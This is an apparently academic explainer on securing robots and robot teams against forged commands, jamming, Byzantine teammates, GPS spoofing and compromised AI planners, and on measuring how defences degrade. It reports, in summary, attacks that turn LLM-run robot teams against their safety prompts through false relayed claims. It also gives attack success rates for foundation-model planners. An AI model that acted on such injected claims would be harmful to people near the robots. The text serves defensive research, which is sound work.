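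Unitree fixed the cloud flaw in July 2026, before Laflamme published, and paid a $5,000 bounty. The flaws on the robot itself were harder to fix, and The Hacker News could not confirm any firmware version that removed them. IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* describes an earlier Bluetooth attack that had already given attackers full control of several Unitree models, including the G1. Fixing individual flaws did not limit what an attacker could do with the next one. Both attacks could spread from robot to robot, though Laflamme tested this with only two G1s in one room.

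Much of the HACMS work is free to use because the researchers released their models, software and tools as open source, although it would be unfair to expect a $20,000 humanoid to match a military helicopter that a government spent years rebuilding. Amorim and colleagues note that the programme's secure autopilot is still not widely used. Part of the reason may be the labour involved, since Rockwell Collins reported that driver software, the code that operates each piece of hardware, was the project's largest source of debugging time, delay and risk.

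### Forged, repeated and late commands

Isolation protects what happens inside the robot, but outside commands still cross a radio link that anyone nearby can interfere with. Each kind of interference needs a different defence.

| Attack on the link | What the robot receives | Main defence | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgery | A command from an impostor | Authentication | The attacker steals a key |
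| Replay | An old, genuine command again | Counter | The robot forgets its count after a restart |
| Delay | A genuine command, too late | Expiry time | The robot's clock is wrong |
| Jamming | Nothing | Lost-link behaviour | The attacker chooses when it starts |

Authentication usually means adding a tag to each message, a short code computed from the message and a secret key:

tag = F(key, counter, time sent, command)

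The robot recomputes the tag and rejects the message if the result differs from the tag that came with it. Without the key, an attacker has practically no chance of producing a valid tag, and changing any part of a message makes its tag invalid. Boeing added this kind of check to the Little Bird. It put a small program between the ground station and its radio so that the ground station's software didn't have to change.

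A tag shows who produced a message but not when. If an attacker records a supervisor's "drive forward" message at nine o'clock and replays it at noon, the tag is still valid. The robot rejects the copy because it accepts only messages with a counter number higher than the last one it accepted.

A counter doesn't reveal that a command was delayed. If an attacker holds back a command and releases it ten seconds later, the robot accepts it because its number is unused and no newer command has arrived. By then a worker may be standing in the way, so the command also needs an expiry time, after which the robot ignores it.

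Say the warehouse robot's base moves at 1 metre per second and each command is valid for 0.2 seconds. If the commands stop, the base travels at most

1 m/s × 0.2 s = 0.2 metres

on a stale command before it begins to brake. Braking at 1 metre per second squared takes another 0.5 metres, so the base needs 0.7 metres of clear floor. At its top speed of 1.5 metres per second, it needs 0.3 metres plus 1.125, or about 1.4.

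The 0.2 seconds must be counted from when the command is sent. If the robot starts the timer when a command arrives, an attacker can hold the command for a minute and it will still count as new. But counting from sending requires the sender's and robot's clocks to agree. If the robot's clock is half a second slow, a robot moving at 1 metre per second can travel an extra half metre on an old command. If the robot sets its clock by GPS, the defence also depends on the GPS receiver. The robot can avoid the need for matching clocks by sending out a new random number every tenth of a second and accepting only commands that include a recent one. A command can't be older than the number it contains, so the robot needs only its own timer.

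A short command lifetime causes more unnecessary stops. Suppose the server sends 20 commands a second. With a lifetime of 0.2 seconds, three lost commands in a row will stop the base. If the radio loses 10% of commands at random, that happens about once a minute, and if it loses 1%, about once in 14 hours. Doubling the lifetime to 0.4 seconds would reduce the stops on the poor link to about one in six days, but the base could travel another 0.2 metres at 1 metre per second before stopping. Buying a better radio is safer than extending the lifetime. These figures don't apply to jamming, because the losses it causes aren't random.

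Authentication also does not stop a hacked robot from putting a valid tag on a false report of its own position, a limit that becomes serious in a team of robots.

### What the robot does when the link goes quiet

Tags and counters don't help against jamming, so the robot needs a plan that works without the link. Cofer and colleagues made it a formal requirement that their aircraft carry out a set "no-communication behaviour" whenever the link to the ground failed. The warehouse base might brake, wait ten seconds and then drive slowly to a parking bay using its own sensors.

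A lost-link plan has to suit a robot under attack as well as one with a weak signal. By jamming the radio, an attacker can trigger the robot's lost-link behaviour without the key needed to send it commands. If a drone always flies home when it loses contact, someone who jams the radio and falsifies the GPS can choose both when it sets off and where it ends up. The plan should therefore rely on as few outside signals as possible, and designers should assume the attacker has read it.

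Many robots can brake or balance without a link, but for those that depend on a distant computer for steering, even short interruptions matter. De Persis and Tesi proved in *Resilient Control under Denial-of-Service* (2013) that such a system stays stable, meaning that its errors die away, if an attacker blocks the link for no more than a certain share of the time on average. Later versions of the condition also limit how often the attacker may start blocking.

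A simplified argument shows where both limits come from. Suppose the robot's error shrinks at rate r while control works and grows at rate g while it doesn't. If control is out for a share s of the time, the error shrinks in the long run when

r × (1 − s) > g × s, which is the same as s < r / (r + g)

The share s is larger than the share of time the link is blocked, because control resumes only with the next successful transmission. If b is the blocked share, f the number of blockages per second and Δ the time between transmissions, then s is at most b + f × Δ. The condition becomes

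b + f × Δ < r / (r + g)

With r = 1 and g = 0.5 per second, the limit is 0.67. Suppose the system transmits every 0.1 seconds. If an attacker blocks the link for 3 seconds out of every 10, the total is 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.31, well within the limit. If the attacker instead blocks it for the same 30% of the time in bursts of 0.06 seconds, five times a second, the total is 0.3 + 5 × 0.1 = 0.8, and the guarantee no longer holds. With the right timing, these bursts could hit every other transmission. In the extreme case, where blockages can recur as fast as the system can transmit, no way of scheduling the updates is certain to keep the system stable, according to *Characterization of full-scale denial-of-service* (2023).

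Stability also doesn't guarantee safety. In the first example, an error that starts at 20 centimetres grows to about 90 during a 3-second blockage, and the base may hit a shelf before the error dies away. De Persis and Tesi left out disturbances and delays as well, and real links have both. Their condition can show that a remote controller will recover from a given amount of jamming, but not that the robot will stay clear of people in the meantime. Braking and obstacle avoidance should therefore run on the robot.

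### An operator who can't get back in

Many designs rely on a person taking over when everything else fails, but this fallback can also fail, as the four-legged Vision 60 robot shows. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026) covers three high-severity flaws in version 5.5.0 of the app that controls the robot.

The flaw that lets an attacker lock out the operator is the lack of any cryptographic check on messages between operator and robot. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12991* (2026), an attacker on the local network can intercept and alter these messages. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-12991* (2026) adds that the attacker can then set up their own connection. The operator's takeover command would have to travel over the channel the attacker controls.

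The emergency stop has a similar problem. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-12989* (2026) lists it among the functions that anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi could use without logging in. The warehouse robot's stop button has its own wiring, so it still works if the radio is hacked. A stop command that shares the app's connection lacks this protection, and an attacker can also send it at will. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-12990* (2026) describes the third flaw, which let a second person connect during a normal session, watch the video and partly control the robot. The operator would notice nothing and so wouldn't know to take back control.

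These records describe what an attacker could do, and none reports an attack on a working robot. The attacker must also be on the robot's network or close to it. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025) had already reported one critical and two high-severity flaws in an earlier version nine months before. NIST, the US standards agency, classes one of them as missing authentication for a critical function.

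Authenticating every message would stop the impostor's commands but not the disconnection, since an attacker in the middle can still discard what the operator sends. The robot therefore also has to act when it loses contact with the operator. The operator's device could send an authenticated "carry on" message several times a second, over a separate radio with its own key, and the robot would enter its minimum-risk condition when the messages stopped. For a four-legged robot, that might mean lying down under control, since cutting the motors could make it collapse. Anyone with a jammer could then make the robot lie down, which is a real drawback for a machine on patrol, but they could no longer keep it walking against its operator's will.

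## Robot teams with a compromised member

Suppose the warehouse robots tell each other which aisles are clear. An attacker takes over one and makes it report that aisle 4 is empty while a worker is kneeling there. The report carries a valid tag because the attacker is using the robot's own key. The other robots can use the tag to confirm who sent the report, but not whether it is true.

Authentication is still worth having because it limits an attacker to one vote per stolen key. Without it, one hacked robot could pose as twenty and outvote the rest. But the team needs some other way to deal with a robot that signs false messages, and there is little research on this. In Liu and colleagues' count, only 4 of 58 attack records and 4 of 61 defence records covered communication between robots.

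### Discarding the extremes

A Byzantine robot is a team member that may send any message and move in any way, including in coordination with other Byzantine robots. In *Certified Impossibility Results for Byzantine-Tolerant Mobile Robots*, Auger, Bouzid and colleagues (2013) studied simple robots that have no memory or radio and only observe each other's positions along a line. They used proof-checking software to confirm that no program can guarantee that the honest robots converge on one point if at least half the team is Byzantine. If the robots don't all move at the same time, a third is enough to rule out that guarantee.

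Robots with radios often reach agreement by averaging. Each one broadcasts a number, such as a proposed meeting point, and then replaces it with the average of its own number and its neighbours'. If a single robot keeps broadcasting the same number instead of averaging, all the others' numbers will eventually converge to it.

W-MSR, short for Weighted-Mean Subsequence Reduced, adds a filter. The designer chooses F, the number of Byzantine neighbours each robot should tolerate. *Maintaining Strong r-Robustness in Reconfigurable Multi-Robot Networks using Control Barrier Functions* (2024) gives the rule:

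1. Of the values strictly above its own, the robot discards the F highest, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
2. Of the values strictly below its own, it discards the F lowest in the same way.
3. It averages the remaining values with its own.

Say F = 1, and a robot proposes meeting at the 10-metre mark. Its five neighbours propose 8, 9, 11, 12 and 50. The robot discards 50 and 8, which leaves

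(9 + 10 + 11 + 12) / 4 = 10.5 metres

Without the filter, the average would be 16.7. If the compromised robot sends 11.5 instead of 50, the filter discards the honest 12 and keeps the false value, but the average is still about 10.4. A robot keeps a false value above its own only if it has discarded F others at least as high. At most F − 1 of those can be false, so at least one honest neighbour sent a value at least as high as the false one.

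### When the filter stops the team agreeing

The filter also discards honest values, such as the 8 in the example, so each robot needs enough neighbours for some honest values to get through. The condition for this is r-robustness. A network is r-robust if, for every pair of non-empty groups with no robots in common, at least one group contains a robot with at least r neighbours outside that group.

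*Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012) gives the main theorem, which is that W-MSR brings the honest robots to agreement if the network is (2F + 1)-robust and no honest robot has more than F Byzantine neighbours. This works because, if the honest robots with the highest values form one group and those with the lowest form another, some robot in one of the groups has at least 2F + 1 neighbours outside its own group. At least F + 1 of those neighbours are honest. The filter discards at most F values on that side, so at least one honest value remains and moves the robot's value towards those outside its group.

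Suppose six robots form a ring, each communicating only with its two neighbours, and F = 1. Three adjacent robots propose 0 metres and the other three propose 10. A robot at the edge of the first group receives one 0 and one 10, and discards the 10. Every robot keeps its original value forever, even though none is sending false values. The ring can't be 3-robust, because no robot has three neighbours.

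Adding links doesn't always help. Suppose a team has two groups of 50 robots, and each robot is in contact with everyone in its own group and one robot in the other. Every robot has 50 neighbours, but if the two groups start with different values, each robot discards the one value from outside its group, and the team again fails to agree. *Robustness of Information Diffusion Algorithms to Locally Bounded Adversaries* (2011) proves that some 2F-robust networks fail, so the theorem's condition is tight.

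For F = 1, the smallest team that can meet the condition is five robots, all in contact with each other. Checking whether a large team meets the condition is hard. According to *Resilient Consensus via Voronoi Communication Graphs* (2022), the general problem is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast for every network.

W-MSR also rejects unusual values whether or not they are true, a problem that better links can't solve. If only one robot has seen a spill, its report is an outlier and can be rejected.

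### Accusations between robots

In *Byzantine Resilience at Swarm Scale* (Wardega, von Hippel and colleagues, 2023), robots check each other's reports against their own observations. If a robot goes to where a teammate reported a target and finds nothing, it broadcasts a signed accusation. The rest of the team can't tell whether the report or the accusation is false. But if honest robots never accuse each other, at least one of the two robots must be Byzantine.

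Each robot then treats each accusation as a pair, the accuser and the accused, and picks the largest set of pairs in which no robot appears twice. It ignores reports from every robot in that set. Each pair contains at least one liar, so with F liars the set has at most F pairs, and the team loses the reports of at most F honest robots.

Blocking an honest robot can cut the team off from information it needs. In one example with seven robots, robots 1 and 6 report false targets. Robot 0 accuses robot 1, and robot 3 accuses both 1 and 6. The method picks the pairs 0–1 and 3–6. This blocks both robots that sent false reports, but it also blocks robot 3, the only one that had seen the real target.

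In a simulation where 200 honest robots and 100 liars tracked a moving target, every honest robot using the method had blocked all 100 liars within about 400 time steps, and tracking errors fell almost to zero. W-MSR failed at the same task. With F = 100, information about the target couldn't spread, because at least 101 honest robots would have had to observe it independently. With F = 15, some robots tracked the target, but the liars never lost their influence.

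Wardega and colleagues claim that W-MSR works whenever the network is (2F + 1)-connected, meaning that at least 2F + 1 robots must be lost to split it. The two groups of 50 are a counterexample, so W-MSR has stricter requirements than they suggest. Their own method also makes a demanding assumption, that honest robots never accuse each other by mistake. A dirty lens could cause such a mistake, and they leave this problem to future work. The simulated liars also broadcast constantly, which gave honest robots many chances to catch them. A liar would be harder to catch if it lied only when no honest robot could see either the target or the place it named.

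### A time limit on misbehaviour

*RoboRebound* (Gandhi, Cai and colleagues, 2025) adds two small trusted chips to each robot instead of trying to work out which robots are sending false information. One chip sits between the sensors and the main computer, and the other between the main computer and the motors and radio. Together they record what passes through them, and the main computer can't alter that record undetected.

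Every few seconds, each robot sends its log to nearby teammates, which rerun its control program on the recorded inputs. If the outputs match, each teammate issues a short-lived token. At most F robots are compromised, so a robot needs valid tokens from F + 1 teammates to ensure that at least one comes from an uncompromised robot. A robot without enough valid tokens goes into a safe mode, which may mean cutting its motors. Gandhi and colleagues call the resulting guarantee bounded-time interaction, meaning that a compromised robot can misbehave only until its tokens expire.

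RoboRebound, a defence for robot teams, relies on two trusted chips that cost about €3 each and run only 106 and 145 lines of C. In a simulation of 25 robots moving as a group, an attacker took over one robot after 15 seconds and used it to broadcast false positions for its teammates. This kept the group away from its destination when the robots ran without RoboRebound. When they used it, the compromised robot soon shut down and the others finished roughly where they would have without an attack.

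The time limit may still be too long. Tokens must last longer than the interval between audits, which was 4 seconds in the simulation. In 4 seconds, the warehouse base could travel 6 metres at its top speed, and the 8-metre-per-second warehouse robots that Gandhi and colleagues mention could travel 32 metres. The researchers suggest keeping robots further apart. Jamming is also a problem because a robot that can't reach its teammates can't renew its tokens. A long enough jam would put uncompromised robots into safe mode too.

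The audit also works only if the control program always gives the same output for the same input. A VLA model that chose its actions partly at random would fail the audit unless the log recorded the random choices. The log records a sensor's readings whether or not they are true, so a robot that responds correctly to a spoofed sensor passes the audit.

### Claims between language models

Some robot teams run on language models and coordinate in sentences, such as "the supervisor has approved entry to zone B". Huang, Liu and colleagues point out in *When Coordination Becomes a Threat* (2026) that a robot may refuse a stranger's request but accept it once a teammate has restated it as a status update.

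The tests used simulated teams with safety instructions in their prompts. When robots talked directly to each other, the first robot turned the attacker's claim into a team message in 92.9% of attempts. When a central planner collected the robots' feedback, the figure was 30.4%. The two kinds of team had different tasks, so the planner may not account for the whole difference.

The Claim Provenance and Verification (CPV) Gate defends a robot team by tracking where a claim came from and checking its supporting evidence before another robot can use it. It cut the rate of safety violations from 70.0% to 36.6%, so just over half of the violations remain. The gate also does not limit how long the team continues to treat a false claim as true once it passes.

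| Defence | What it trusts | How long harm can last |
|---|---|---|
| W-MSR | At most F liars near each robot, a robust network | Indefinitely, but within the range of honest values |
| Blocklist | Honest robots' accusations, secure identities | Until enough accusations spread |
| RoboRebound | Two chips per robot, a repeatable control program, a working radio | Until the tokens expire |
| CPV Gate | Records of each claim's source, supporting evidence | No limit once a false claim passes |

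A team can also check a report by physical inspection. In *Containing Behavioral Cascades from Manipulated Claims in LLM-Powered Multi-Robot Systems*, Bin Khalid and Min (2026) study a team that has already accepted a false report of an obstacle. Their system sends selected robots to inspect the location, lets a few others change their plans temporarily, and keeps the rest on their existing routes.

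Inspections take time that the robots could spend on their task. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Lie Rarely, Lie Big*, worked out what this checking achieves in a simulated survey, where four robots measure the cells of a grid and can re-measure each other's. Let q be the chance that a teammate re-checks a record, V the largest possible lie, and ε the number of extra alarms the liar is willing to cause on average. The liar can tell about ε/q lies, and each does damage V if nobody checks it, so roughly

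damage ≈ ε × V × (1 − q) / q

Robots following a fixed script re-checked 35% of a teammate's records, while robots run by a small language model re-checked 72%. According to the formula, the higher rate cuts the possible damage almost fivefold. The measured reduction was smaller, with total map error falling by a factor of about 2.8, from 278 to 99, when the lying robot was allowed two extra alarms.

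If teammates check less than about 89% of records, a compromised robot does best by falsifying a few records by enormous amounts, choosing the ones its teammates are least likely to check. Once the teammates have used up their measurements, they can't catch any further lies, so Anand and Pappas recommend setting a deadline for new records and saving some checks for afterwards.

### When every drone is wrong together

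If an attacker gives one drone in a swarm a false satellite position, its neighbours adjust to keep the formation, and one of them may hit an obstacle. *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman, 2026) presents two tools that search for such collisions in simulated missions. The tools' average success rates ranged from 48.8% to 86.5%, although one tool found no collisions when the swarm used a different control algorithm.

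The team can catch this attack by measuring the distances between drones by radio, because the spoofed drone's reported position won't match those distances. In simulations in *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (Park and Yoo, 2026), this check reliably identified the affected drone once the error exceeded about 1.5 metres.

Park and Yoo's main subject is a harder case, in which the attacker slowly shifts every drone's satellite position by the same amount b. If xᵢ and xⱼ are the true positions of two drones, the difference between their reported positions is

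(xᵢ + b) − (xⱼ + b) = xᵢ − xⱼ

The shift cancels out, so the reported positions still match the measured distances. Two existing checks of this kind did little better than guessing. An exact version of one flagged 1.7% of the attacks when its threshold allowed false alarms in 5% of normal runs.

These drones all run the right program and accurately report their receivers' readings, so none of them is Byzantine. W-MSR would average values that are all wrong by the same amount. No drone would have reason to accuse another, and a RoboRebound audit would reproduce every command. A provenance check would trace each claim to an honest source and find that teammates agree with it.

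A drone can still detect the attack by itself, by comparing its satellite position with its motion sensor readings. A monitor that did this caught all 20 simulated attacks at each speed from 2 to 20 centimetres per second, with one false alarm in ten normal flights. However, detecting the attack doesn't give the drones their true positions.

The drones can recover their positions only if some of them have an anchor, a position source that doesn't use satellites, such as a camera that recognises landmarks at known places. The radio distances give the shape of the swarm, and the program moves and turns that shape until it fits the anchors. It needs at least three accurate anchors that aren't in a straight line. To reject anchors that give false positions, it tries every set of three and keeps the fit that agrees with the most anchors.

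When no anchors sent false data, this cut the median position error from 11.7 metres to 0.37 metres. When 25% of the anchors sent false data, the error was 0.76 metres, compared with 5.4 metres for an ordinary fit that used all the anchors. Park and Yoo repeated the test in a more realistic simulation with real autopilot software. The error was 0.31 metres with 25% of the anchors sending false data and 2.27 metres with 50%. At 50%, the anchors sending correct data are no longer a majority, so the fit may match the false data instead.

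Anchors can also drift, which can hide a slow attack. If they drift by up to 1 centimetre per second during an 80-second flight, the detector must ignore errors of up to 80 centimetres. If an attack starts after 20 seconds and the drift hides part of it, the attacker's shift can reach 160 centimetres before the detector reacts. Over the remaining 60 seconds, any attack slower than 160 / 60 ≈ 2.7 centimetres per second therefore goes unnoticed. With sensor noise, the measured limit was about 4 centimetres per second, enough to move the swarm 2.4 metres in one flight. A detector that looks for a sudden change in the drift can do better, unless the attack and the drift begin together.

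All of this work was in simulation, with no real radio signals or drones. It also assumes that the attacker can't falsify the distances between drones.

### What a team can share

In a simulation of eight drones, the attack shifted their satellite positions by about 10.1 metres. Four of the drones had anchors, which gave them an outside reference. The method located those four to within 0.33 metres and the others to within 0.39 metres. Cooperation let the method locate the drones without anchors almost as accurately, but it could not have replaced the anchors.

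The warehouse fleet needs outside references too, even though it doesn't use satellites. Every robot finds its position by matching lidar scans against the same stored map. If an attacker shifted that map by a metre, every robot's position estimate would be off by a metre, but the estimates would still be consistent with each other. Floor markers at surveyed points would expose the error, as long as the robots didn't get the markers' coordinates from the same server as the map. Robots that had just crossed a marker could then correct the others. The fleet would still need blocklists and audits to deal with a robot that reported false marker readings.

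## Measuring how a defence degrades

The drone recovery method PID-Piper worked with one false sensor but failed with two. A single success rate gives little information about a defence like this. To find out where a defence fails, testers have to measure it at several attack strengths and with each component compromised in turn.

### Two curves for one attack

Suppose testers shift the warehouse robot's lidar readings by a set distance and have the robot attempt 100 deliveries at each setting. They record how many deliveries it completes and, separately, how many include a safety violation, such as driving within half a metre of a person. To compare defences that start from different levels, they divide by the result without an attack:

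performance retained = task success under attack / task success without an attack

Here are invented results for two defences.

| Lidar shift | A: performance retained | A: violations | B: performance retained | B: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.25 m | 90% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.50 m | 80% | 0% | 100% | 15% |
| 0.75 m | 70% | 1% | 70% | 40% |
| 1.00 m | 60% | 2% | 0% | 85% |

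A common summary is the area under the curve, which is the average performance retained over the whole range. Joining the points with straight lines gives

A: (½ × 100 + 90 + 80 + 70 + ½ × 60) / 4 = 80%

B: (½ × 100 + 100 + 100 + 70 + ½ × 0) / 4 = 80%

The two areas are equal, but A loses ten points at each step, while B works perfectly up to half a metre and is useless at one metre. Testers should therefore also report the collapse point, the weakest attack that pushes a result past a limit they chose before the test. If the limit is 50% of normal performance, B collapses between 0.75 and 1 metre. Repeatedly testing the midpoint of that range and keeping the half that contains the collapse would locate it to within a centimetre in five rounds.

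Safety violations appear before task success falls. At half a metre, B still completes as many deliveries as before, but 15% of them break a safety rule, which a chart of task success alone would miss. Task success can also fall without collisions. A black wrist-camera image and a frozen one both ruined a VLA model's success rate, but only the frozen one made the arm hit its surroundings.

A weaker attack can do more harm than a stronger one. If a consistency check rejects any lidar scan that is more than 60 centimetres out, a shift of 55 centimetres can do more damage than a shift of two metres because the check accepts it. Imrell and colleagues' degradation function can never rise as an attacker compromises more devices, but a measured curve can dip and recover, so testers need to cover the middle of the range as well as its ends.

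### A truck with a stuck cooling fan

Performance also changes during an attack, and the US Army Research Laboratory has tried to measure the change. In *An Experimentation Infrastructure for Quantitative Measurements of Cyber Resilience*, Ellis, Parker and colleagues (2023) connected real vehicle control units from a Toyota test kit to a simulated military truck. The truck drove itself over simulated terrain, and a fault in the control units changed how it drove.

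Ellis and colleagues' example attack keeps the truck's engine cooling fan switched on. The fan uses about 50 horsepower, which cuts the turning force available at the wheels by roughly a quarter. The truck's defence monitors the engine temperature, waits to confirm that an odd reading persists, and then reinstalls the fan controller's software, which takes the controller offline for 20 seconds. The researchers ran the attack at two times and compared the truck's fuel efficiency with that of a run without an attack.

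| | Early attack | Late attack |
|---|---|---|
| Attack starts | 283 s | 619 s |
| Efficiency starts to fall | 307 s | 669 s |
| Efficiency starts to recover | 408 s | 774 s |
| Area lost while the runs differed | 10.76% | 11.42% |

Recovery began 125 seconds after the start of the attack in one run and 155 seconds after it in the other. Measured from the first visible effect, the times were nearly the same, at 101 and 105 seconds. The malware only stopped the fan from switching off, so it probably had no visible effect until the controller would next have switched the fan off. A "time to recovery" given without its starting point could be off by half a minute here.

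Kott, Weisman and Vandekerckhove (2023), in *Mathematical Modeling of Cyber Resilience*, supply the model behind the recovery times. They call everything that helps the vehicle resist and recover "bonware", including physical features such as an engine that is slow to overheat. Let F be how well the vehicle is working, with 1 as normal, M the strength of the malware and B the strength of the bonware. Then

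rate of change of F = B × (1 − F) − M × F

Malware does damage in proportion to what still works, and bonware repairs in proportion to what is missing. If both keep running, F settles where the two effects cancel:

F = B / (M + B)

For the early attack, Ellis and colleagues estimated the malware's strength, M, at 0.008 and the bonware's strength, B, at 0.048. Although the bonware was six times as strong, it would have restored only 0.048 / 0.056 ≈ 86% of normal function if the malware had stayed active during the repair, so removing the malware matters more than repairing faster.

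Kott and colleagues built the model because the area under the curve reveals so little about what happened. The laboratory's overall resilience score is the average of F over the mission:

R = (1 / T) × the area under F from time 0 to time T

A truck that stops for 40 seconds of an 800-second mission scores 0.95, and so does one that runs at 90% for 400 seconds. The score also depends on mission length, so the same 40-second stop in a 1,600-second mission scores 0.975, although the defence is no better.

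The estimates of M and B can also be unreliable. In *Piecewise Linear and Stochastic Models for the Analysis of Cyber Resilience*, Weisman, Kott and Vandekerckhove (2023) generated artificial data from known values and then tried to recover those values. The fitted curve matched the data well, but the estimate of how fast the malware faded was about 77 times too high. Very different combinations of malware and bonware activity can produce the same curve, so the measured times and the depth of the drop are safer to compare than the fitted strengths.

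Weisman, Kott and colleagues (2025) extend the laboratory's work in *Quantitative Measurement of Cyber Resilience*, which sets out a method for collecting such data in repeatable experiments as a truck travels its route. Repeatable experiments are necessary because two runs can't show how much the results vary by chance.

For robots, the larger limitation is that F doesn't measure harm. In the model, F can't fall below zero, the score for a truck that achieves nothing, so a truck that malware drives into a crowd would score no worse than one it leaves parked. Fuel efficiency isn't a safety measure either, and Ellis and colleagues smoothed it over 72 seconds, long enough to hide any brief, violent movement. The method suits the task-success curve, but testers need a separate record of violations.

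### Timing the alarm and the repair

The 101 seconds in the truck experiment combine noticing the problem, waiting to be sure and reinstalling the software. A designer who wants to shorten them needs separate times:

time to detection = time of the alarm − time the attack starts

time to recovery = time safe operation resumes − time the attack starts

*Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports the stages separately. Its system compares the vehicle's software with a stored fingerprint of the trusted version. It detected a malicious update within 0.030 seconds and restored the trusted configuration within another 0.002 seconds. At top speed, the warehouse base would travel about 5 centimetres in those 0.032 seconds. In a physical test, a small model car kept driving on a backup perception module after someone tampered with its software, and stopped correctly at a stop sign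 ten seconds later.

These detection times are excellent, but they apply to altered software, which a fingerprint check exposes at once. A false GPS signal changes no files, so that check can't detect it, and in the drone tests a gradual one went unnoticed for 15 to 18 seconds. A detection time is therefore of little use unless the type of attack is also given.

Measurements of detection delay also have to include the attacks that the detector misses. Suppose a detector catches nine attacks after one second each and misses a tenth for the whole of a 60-second test. Its average delay is one second if the missed attack is left out, and 6.9 seconds if it is counted as 60. Even 6.9 is too low, because the alarm would have come after the test ended, if at all. It is clearest to report the share of attacks detected within a stated deadline, such as the time the robot can safely run on predictions.

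In their survey of world models, Liu and colleagues recommend continuing the measurements after the attack ends. A robot that learns from its own experience may store what happened during the attack as normal, and a test that stops with the attack would miss the effect on later tasks.

### Harmful plans and harmful outcomes

An attack on a robot's planner can succeed on paper and fail on the floor. Liu and colleagues, in their survey of robots that use foundation models, define a success rate for each. For N attacks with goal G,

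planning attack success = (number of attacks whose plan meets G) / N

physical attack success = (number of attacks whose final physical state meets G) / N

Say testers try 200 malicious requests on the warehouse robot. The planner produces a harmful plan for 120 of them, and 18 end in the harm the attacker wanted. Planning attack success is 60% and physical attack success is 9%. The action filter may have caused the 51-point gap, but the gap may also be luck. For instance, the arm may have been too imprecise to carry out the plans, in which case a better arm would make the robot more dangerous. Testers can find out whether the filter is responsible by running the same attacks in simulation with the filter switched off.

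Liu and colleagues also suggest dividing the physical rate by the planning rate as a rough measure of how often harmful plans lead to physical harm. In the example, that gives 0.15. The ratio isn't a probability, because harm can also start after planning. If a compromised VLA model swings the robot's arm at people while carrying out harmless plans, testers might count 10 harmful plans and 30 harmful outcomes, a ratio of 3. For every attack, testers should record both whether the plan was harmful and whether the outcome was, so that they can see which harms followed from a harmful plan.

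The physical formula also has a gap because it checks only the final state. An arm that hits a worker and then drops the box into the tote would pass. For goals such as not hitting people, testers have to check every moment of the run.

If a robot predicts the results of its actions, Liu and colleagues recommend in their world-model survey that testers also log the predicted outcome, the safety check's decision and the actual outcome. Comparing the three shows how often the robot approved an action that turned out to be unsafe. Liu and colleagues know of no public benchmark that provides these records.

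### The robot that never moves

The usual headline for a defence is the reduction in attack success:

reduction = attack success without the defence − attack success with it

A defence that switches the robot off would get the best possible score for reducing successful attacks, at least against attackers who want the robot to do something. Liu and colleagues object to a defence that always refuses for the same reason, and they list the drawbacks that researchers should report alongside the reduction. A hypothetical comparison shows why researchers should report both.

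| | No defence | Robot switched off | Action filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 80% | 0% | 8% |
| Reduction | – | 80 points | 72 points |
| Task success without an attack | 95% | 0% | 92% |
| False stops per hour | 0 | Never runs | 0.5 |
| Added delay per command | 0 | – | 5 ms |
| Attacked tasks finished safely | 15% | 0% | 70% |

The filter is plainly the best of the three, though it comes second on the only figure that many papers put in their summary.

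False stops and added delay can both look small in the wrong unit. A check that runs 20 times a second and wrongly stops the robot 0.1% of the time causes 72 stops an hour. Workers who have to restart a robot every minute will look for a way to switch the check off. Average delay can also mislead. At 1.5 metres per second, a robot travels less than a centimetre during an extra 5 milliseconds of delay, but if one command in a thousand takes half a second, the robot travels 75 centimetres before that command takes effect. The distance travelled during the longest delay is the one to compare with the robot's stopping distance.

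The recovery rate should cover all attacked tasks, including those where the detector raised no alarm. Otherwise, a detector could score higher by detecting only the attacks that are easy to recover from.

### An average of 53% or a minimum of 5%

Suppose that testers have measured a defence under several compromises, with these invented results.

| What the attacker controls | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|
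| No component | 98% |
| Camera | 60% |
| Communication link | 95% |
| State estimate | 5% |

The 98% does not measure how the defence performs on a compromised robot, though a manufacturer would be tempted to advertise it. The average over the three compromises is (60 + 95 + 5) / 3 ≈ 53%, and the worst-component score is 5%.

The average has the advantage of using all the results, so it rises when engineers raise the camera figure from 60% to 90%, while the worst-component score stays at 5%. It is also a sensible forecast if the attacker can't choose which component to compromise, for example when malware spreads to whichever robot part runs a vulnerable program. Even then, the forecast should weight each compromise by how often it occurs, whereas a plain average treats them as equally common.

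But most attackers can choose which component to attack, and one who can forge the state estimate will succeed 95% of the time, however secure the communication link is. Testers can also easily inflate the average without changing the robot. Adding three more components for which the defence blocks 95% of attacks would raise it to 74%.

The worst-component score resists that trick, but it has its own problems. It ignores how hard each compromise is to achieve. Say a particular attacker has a 50% chance of gaining control of the camera and a 10% chance of gaining control of the state estimate. The chance of a successful attack is then

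camera: 0.5 × 0.40 = 20%

state estimate: 0.1 × 0.95 = 9.5%

This attacker should target the camera, even though the defence handles a compromised camera far better. The score also becomes useless if the list includes a component that no defence can do without, such as the motors, because every defence scores close to zero against an attacker who controls them directly.

The worst-component score is still the better headline figure, provided the testers state which components they assume an attacker can reach. The 5% shows what needs fixing and stays true until an engineer changes the design, whereas estimates of how hard a break-in is go out of date as soon as someone publishes a new flaw. The full table belongs directly below it, because a buyer whose robots have a well-protected state estimate may care more about the 60%.

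The same choice arises within each row. The camera's 60% is an average over the pictures, lighting and positions in the test. Liu and colleagues advise testers of world models to search these conditions for the ones where an attack works best, rather than average over them.

### What ten trials can show

All of these percentages come from a limited number of attempts, and on real robots the number is often tiny. A 95% Wilson interval gives a range of true success rates that fit the result reasonably well. For a success rate p in n trials, it runs from

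(p + z²/2n − z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

to the same expression with a plus sign before the square root, where z = 1.96. Nine successes in ten trials give a range of about 60% to 98%. The method assumes that every trial has the same chance of success and that no trial affects another.

Suh and colleagues are among the researchers who report these intervals. Their real arm had joint readings, and they ran ten trials per condition.

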